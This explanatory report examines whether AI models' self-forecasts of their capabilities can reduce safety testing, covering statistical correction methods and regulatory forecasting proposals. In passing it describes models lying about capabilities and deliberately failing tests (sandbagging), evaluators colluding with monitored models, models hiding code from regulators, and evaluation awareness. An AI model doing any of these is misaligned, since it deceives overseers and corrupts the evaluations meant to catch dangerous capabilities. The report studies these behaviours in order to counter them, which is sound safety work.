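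Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, tested whether such denials are lies. They asked open-weight models from three families more than a hundred questions about consciousness. They also trained classifiers on the models' internal activity to detect what a model treats as true, even when it writes something else. The models consistently denied being sentient, and the classifiers gave no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful. This result doesn't distinguish a correct denial from sincere error or trained modesty, and the classifiers could also have missed a lie.

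The method would be easier to check on capabilities, because researchers can find out whether a model can do a task. They could collect tasks that a model passes in tests but denies being able to do, and see whether a classifier detects a belief that contradicts the denial. The classifier would also need validation, because in Taylor and colleagues' game, classifiers of this kind correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model but also flagged the harmless models' odd habits.

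Changing the question can provide some evidence without access to a model's internal activity.

| Reason for a false "I cannot" | A change that might alter the answer | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | removing the benefit of a low forecast | random audits with a penalty |
| Ignorance | showing the model its results on similar tasks | training on measured results |
| Trained modesty | asking about an equally capable model | training the model to distinguish "can" from "will" |

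None of these checks is conclusive. If a model answers "I cannot" only when admitting a skill would lead to restrictions, ignorance is an unlikely explanation. But Summerfield and colleagues' objection applies here too, since the model may treat the mention of restrictions as a hint about the desired answer. A model that answers the same way when nothing is at stake may be modest, or it may assume that every question about dangerous skills has consequences.

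Blandfort and Pawar had little success in making misconduct easier for models to admit, but they found that models' self-assessments contained some information about their behavior. A higher rating could go with more of a behavior in one model and less of it in another. They attribute this to a distortion in how models report the information, which would be neither lying nor ignorance. A developer would therefore need test results from a particular model to know how to interpret its answers.

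A developer can check a particular "I cannot" without knowing its cause, because a successful test refutes it in every case. But the cause affects whether the developer can generalize from the denials it tests to the ones it doesn't. If the model is ignorant of its abilities or modest about them, its untested denials are probably wrong about as often as a randomly tested sample, and the developer can estimate how many dangerous skills it has missed. If the model is lying and can recognize a test, it may fail on purpose, which would make the estimate too low.

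## Combining forecasts with a smaller number of real tests

A developer can use a model's forecasts without trusting them. It can collect a forecast for every task, run a random sample of the tests, and use the results to correct the forecasts for the rest. The number of tests this saves depends on how closely the forecasts follow the results.

### Correcting many forecasts with a few tests

The general method comes from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023). It was designed for scientific work such as determining protein structures, where machine-learning predictions are far cheaper than laboratory measurements. The method combines the two, so that scientists can make use of the predictions without treating them as measurements and inheriting their errors.

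Suppose a developer has written 1,000 tasks, and the model's forecasts for them average 80%. The developer runs 100 of the tasks, chosen at random. The forecasts for those 100 averaged 78%, but the model passed only 55%, so they were 23 points too high. The developer subtracts 23 from 80 and estimates a success rate of 57% for the whole set. In general,

estimate = mean forecast on all tasks − (mean forecast on tested tasks − success rate on tested tasks).

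The test results alone would give an estimate of 55%. The forecasts add 2 points because the model predicted a slightly lower success rate on the sampled tasks than on the full set. This adjustment removes some of the error due to chance if the forecasts track difficulty, but adds noise if they don't.

Uniform overconfidence does not change the estimate. If every forecast had been 20 points lower, both forecast averages would have fallen by 20 points and the estimate would still be 57%. The estimate is right on average over random samples even when the predictions are biased (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 2026).

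This also removes much of the model's incentive to understate its abilities. A model that forecast 0% for every task would leave the developer with the ordinary test result of 55%. The model could reliably lower the estimate only by failing tests, so the developer still has to guard against sandbagging on them.

### How many tests the forecasts save

The developer can improve the estimate by giving the forecasts a weight, λ:

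estimate = success rate on tested tasks + λ × (mean forecast on all tasks − mean forecast on tested tasks).

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the forecasts. With many forecasts, the best weight is the slope of the straight line that best predicts test results from forecasts.

The two imaginary models from the start of this report show the least and the most that forecasts can help. Model A forecast 70% for every task, so the two averages in parentheses are always equal and the forecasts save no tests. Model B forecast 90% for the tasks it passed and 80% for those it failed. A 10-point difference in forecast goes with a 100-point difference in success, so the best weight is 10. With that weight, any sample with at least one pass and one failure would give B's true success rate of 60% exactly. With a weight of 1, B's forecasts would save only about 19% of the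 tests.

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, work out the savings between these extremes. Let *r* be the correlation between forecast and result, *n* the number of tests and *N* the number of further tasks with only a forecast. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

(variance of results / *n*) × (1 − *r*² × *N* / (*n* + *N*)).

As *N* grows, the last fraction approaches 1, and the number of tests needed for the same precision falls to about 1 − *r*² times the original number. The table shows how many tests combined with forecasts would match the precision of 100 tests without them.

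| Correlation of forecast with result | Tests needed with unlimited forecasts | Tests needed with forecasts for 100 untested tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 94 | 97 |
| 0.53 | 72 | 85 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 44 |

The first two correlations are Blandfort and Pawar's averages, one for self-forecasts with the exact test items and one for the cross-model mean. The third is hypothetical. Their correlations compare forecasts with measured rates across conditions, such as academic subjects, not with individual test results, so the table is an illustration, not a prediction of what a developer would save.

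Because the formula squares the correlation, moderately good forecasts save few tests. A developer needs a correlation of about 0.71 to halve the number of tests. The last column also matters because someone has to write a task for the model to read for each forecast. For dangerous capabilities, writing these tasks may be a large part of the cost.

Earlier results allow two rough calculations for individual tests. In Kaddour and colleagues' study of software repairs, Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts had an AUROC of 0.64 and its success rate was 27%. If its forecasts for passed and failed tasks followed two normal curves of equal width, the correlation between forecasts and results would be about 0.22, and 95 of every 100 tests would still be needed. The counts for Claude Sonnet 4's refusal forecasts in Gondil's study imply a much higher correlation of about 0.84, which would reduce the number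 needed to 29.

Refusal tests already take few resources to run, though, and a rule based on how harmful each request was would have made roughly as many of them unnecessary without asking the model to forecast its own behavior.

### A limit on what yes-or-no forecasts can save

A better statistical correction would not make up for weak forecasts. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method using only randomly sampled results and yes-or-no predictions can beat the weighted estimate. They studied language models used as judges, which grade another model's answers in place of a human expert. If the judge agrees with the true grades no more often than the tested model answers correctly, using its grades can save at most half of the expert's work.

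The same mathematics applies if a self-forecast replaces the judge's grade. If a model passes 70% of its tasks and its answers of "I can" or "I cannot" are right at most 70% of the time, its forecasts can't save more than half of the tests. The same limit holds, with passes and failures swapped, for a model that passes 10% of its tasks and forecasts correctly at most 90% of the time. To save more than half, a model has to forecast better than someone who always predicts the more common result.

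Even highly accurate forecasts may not reduce the number of real tests needed. A model that answers "I cannot" to every task may usually be right, but its forecasts can't replace any tests because they never vary.

Dorner and colleagues also measured how much labeling judges could save on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons. The best possible saving was usually less than half, and often much less. The exceptions were mainly cases where a strong model judged a much weaker one. Similarly, in earlier studies that they review, a set of expert labels combined with predictions was rarely worth more than one and a half times as many labels alone. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which presents a software library for evaluating AI systems, calls this equivalent number the effective sample size. If 72 tests with forecasts give as precise an estimate as 100 tests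 without them, their effective sample size is 100.

### When there are only a few tests

In practice, a developer has to estimate the best weight from the same tests that it uses to measure the success rate. With few tests, the weight may be badly wrong. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculate when this makes the forecasts harmful. For normally distributed data and unlimited forecasts, the weighted estimate beats the test results alone only if

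*r* > 1 / √(*n* − 2).

At a correlation of 0.24, the developer needs about 20 tests before the forecasts help. The estimate is also slightly biased, and the usual formula can make it look more precise than it is. Mani and colleagues analyze a safer procedure that splits the tests in half, estimates the weight on one half, applies it to the other, then swaps the halves and repeats. At the same correlation, this procedure needs about 40 tests before the forecasts help. Both test counts are rough guides because pass-or-fail results don't follow a normal curve.

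Developers rarely have that many results from the most expensive evaluations. A developer may run a limit eval, the hardest feasible test of a capability, only once for a given model. One result isn't enough to measure how well the forecasts track success, so the developer has no basis for setting the weight.

A laboratory trial leaves more room to reduce the number of real tests because it has many participants, but each forecast would have to be about a person instead of a task. Chen and colleagues show that the variance in each group shrinks more when forecasts and results in that group are more strongly correlated. A correlation of 0.24 in both groups would reduce a trial of 153 participants, like the one that CSIS describes, to about 144. The developer would also need forecasts for many more volunteers who never enter the laboratory.

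### Choosing which tasks to test

The correction works only if the tested tasks represent the untested ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues' basic method assumes that both come from the same distribution. A developer therefore can't run 100 cheap coding exercises and use the forecast errors on them to correct a model's forecasts about computer intrusions. Every expensive task must have some chance of being selected for testing. They extend the method to certain differences between the two sets, but nobody has measured how a model's forecast errors differ between harmless and dangerous tasks.

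Forecasts may also be more accurate on some dangerous tasks than on others. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) divides tasks into groups and corrects each group separately. A developer could use one correction for cybersecurity and another for biology. This gives more precise estimates when forecast quality varies between groups, but each correction relies on fewer tests. A developer who spreads 20 tests evenly over four groups has five per group. By Mani and colleagues' formula, the correlation between forecasts and test results within a group would then have to exceed 0.58 before a separately estimated weight helped.

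The developer can give some tasks a higher chance of selection than others. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* describes versions of the method that test more often where a prediction is uncertain, or that account for the relative cost of tests and predictions. For safety, the developer could instead concentrate on the tasks that the model is most likely to pass.

Suppose there are 100 dangerous tasks. The developer tests the 20 with the highest forecasts and 20 chosen at random from the other 80. The model passes 15 tasks in the first group and two in the second. Each task in the second group represents four of those 80, so the developer estimates that the model can do 15 + 2 × 4 = 23 of the 100.

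This design finds 17 dangerous skills in 40 tests and gives an estimate of about six more among the 60 untested tasks. That estimate is very uncertain, because two passes in 20 tests could occur with anywhere from zero to about 20 skills remaining. The random group also serves as an audit of the model's low forecasts, as in the scheme for deterring false answers.

### What an average leaves out

Even a precise average can be the wrong quantity for a safety decision. A developer needs to know whether the model can complete the few tasks that would enable a catastrophe, and that is hard to infer from its success rate over 1,000 tasks.

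Rare successes are also expensive to measure. Chen and colleagues' formulas imply that, for a true success rate *p*, the squared standard error of the estimate, relative to *p*, is about

(1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*²) / (*n* × *p*).

Suppose the developer wants a standard error no larger than a fifth of the success rate. Without forecasts, this takes 25 tests if the model succeeds half the time and 2,475 if it succeeds 1% of the time. With unlimited forecasts and a correlation of 0.53, the numbers fall to 18 and about 1,780. The estimate of 1,780 is probably optimistic, because it assumes the forecasts pick out rare successes as well as they pick out common ones.

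Forecasts don't help if the model fails every test in the sample, which is the result a developer would most like to take as evidence that the model is safe. Because the results don't vary, their correlation with the forecasts can't be estimated, and the forecasts get zero weight. The upper limit on the model's success rate then depends only on the number of failures. At 95% confidence, that limit is about 3% after 100 failures on randomly chosen tasks and about 4% after 72, and forecasts can't make up for the 28 missing tests.

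### Starting from measured behavior

A developer could also run a few tests first and use the model's behavior in them to predict the results of the rest. Za, Panos and Čuhel tested this on seven leading models in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They analyzed more than 200,000 decisions in scenarios from game theory, where each agent's result depends on what the others choose. Their method uses a model's behavior in 5 to 10 calibration scenarios to predict what it will do in scenarios it has not yet faced.

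On average, the predictions accounted for about half of the variation in behavior (R² = 0.51), and the best result was 0.70. A predictor with the average R² for individual test results would reduce the number of tests needed from 100 to 49, while self-forecasts with a correlation of 0.24 would reduce it only to 94. But the two figures come from different kinds of behavior, and decisions in simple games may be easier to predict from one another than computer intrusions are.

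Za and colleagues also found that the same instruction to be "rational" had opposite effects on different families of models, so an average over other models could predict a change in the wrong direction. Testing each model separately on a few calibration scenarios would show which way it responds.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) combines questions with measured behavior in another way. It infers an underlying belief from some of a model's responses, such as its probability estimates, and uses that belief to predict the model's decisions. The strongest models nearly always acted when the inferred belief passed a threshold, while weaker models followed their beliefs only loosely. In a harder test on a subject not used to fit the method, predictions for weaker models became significantly less accurate. Because the probability questions are about the situation rather than the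 model, this approach doesn't require the model to forecast its own behavior.

The most relevant experiment on dangerous capabilities is in *Scalable Delphi* (2026), where panels of language models estimated an AI agent's scores on cybersecurity benchmarks. The panels saw descriptions of the agents and all the results except the one they had to estimate. Simply predicting the average score of the other agents gave typical errors of 12 to 20 percentage points on the three benchmarks. All five language models used as panels had substantially smaller errors.

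On one benchmark, however, the largest error was for an agent that outperformed every agent the panel had seen. This case matters most when a developer evaluates a new model. A few real tests of the new model would show that it was outside the earlier range, but the experiment did not measure how many tests that would take.

### Forecasts from separate evaluators

Forecasts could also help a regulator decide when to intervene, as the economist Jason Abaluck proposes in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026). He argues that commitments tied to demonstrated capabilities, such as Karnofsky's tripwires, may act too late, because a dangerous change could already have happened in something nobody measured.

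Under Abaluck's proposal, a government agency or its contractor would run several forecasting models, called evaluators. Developers would have to give these evaluators read-only access to code, training runs and research notes. Each evaluator would independently estimate the probability of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the developer went ahead with its current plans. A high enough probability would trigger regulatory action, most naturally a pause in development and a human audit. Work could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low for a fixed period.

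Abaluck wants each forecast to be as precise as a betting-market contract. In his example, OpenAI gives the public general access to a future model, GPT-7, before June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards. The evaluators forecast the probability that an AI-assisted biological incident, substantially caused by access to GPT-7, kills at least a million people by June 2029.

An AI evaluator studies another system using its developer's records, which a model answering questions about itself normally doesn't have. The evaluator predicts events in the world rather than its own behavior, and those events depend on attackers and safeguards as well as on the studied system's skill. It also doesn't need privileged access to its own workings, so the weak evidence that models have such access doesn't count against the proposal.

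The separation doesn't remove the incentive problem. Evaluators would be built on leading AI models, and Abaluck acknowledges that the models they monitor might collude with them, for instance by offering them something for a misleading forecast. He suggests using evaluators from different sources, not telling laboratories which ones are in use, and setting off an alert if there is any communication. Developers or their models might also hide records. Abaluck would punish deliberate concealment with fines, loss of permission to train or release models, and criminal liability, but he doubts that regulators could entirely prevent models from hiding code.

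To protect trade secrets, the evaluators would run in a secure environment without outgoing network access. They would release only probabilities and, for the regulator, sealed explanations.

Disasters are too rare to show whether an evaluator forecasts them well. Abaluck would therefore score the evaluators on more frequent events, such as release dates, benchmark results of unreleased models and minor security incidents. Before relying on evaluators, he would require comparing them with human forecasters on the same questions, including superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions).

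Abaluck's own evidence comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. The best models' Brier scores improved between 2024 and 2025–26, and he concludes that these models are now about as good as the median member of the public but worse than superforecasters. Human forecasters answered only the July 2024 questions, so he had to link the two periods through models that took part in both. This evidence doesn't show whether inside information would improve the forecasts, which he lists among the steps that still need validation.

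Accurate forecasts of frequent events would also be limited evidence of accuracy on rare ones. Suppose an evaluator gives many events a probability of 1%. The agency would need about 400 resolved forecasts to distinguish a true frequency of 1% from 2% by two standard errors. It could collect that many for minor incidents, but not for disasters.

A pause would also prevent the regulator from scoring the forecast that caused it. If the regulator blocks GPT-7, nobody finds out whether its release would have led to a disaster, so false alarms go undetected. Random audits can't solve this, because the regulator could hardly allow a random sample of the releases it believed to be dangerous.

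Barnett and Thiergart argue in *Declare and Justify* (2024) that regulators should require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, including the assumption that forecasts of future capabilities are accurate. Such forecasts had no track record in 2024, and Barnett and Thiergart warned that dangerous models might arrive before there had been enough generations of models to establish one. Abaluck's frequent validation events could help build a track record sooner, but only for the kinds of events that occur often.

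Abaluck does not set a general threshold for intervention, but he says that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would call for immediate action. He proposes the evaluators as an additional source of warnings, not as a replacement for red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior, or for monitoring models' written reasoning. If developers ran fewer tests, the evaluators would have fewer results to study.

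### Self-reports in system cards

Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5 in its system card as unusually skeptical of its self-reports and says that it repeatedly asks for verification. This remark is from an assessment of model welfare, which considers how the model responds to its circumstances, and does not concern forecasts of dangerous capabilities.

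Elsewhere in the same card, Anthropic uses evidence beyond what Mythos 5 writes about itself. It reports that the model often takes into account that it may be in an evaluation, without always mentioning this, and introduces more detailed measurements of that awareness. It also uses analyses of the model's internal activity as evidence that Mythos 5 represents some of its reckless actions as transgressive while carrying them out.

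Claude Opus 5 expresses similar doubts. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic's welfare assessment found that the model called its own reports unreliable 97% of the time, citing its inability to introspect. A warning that accompanies nearly every report can't help a developer decide which reports to trust. The warning is also a self-report, which training may have shaped.
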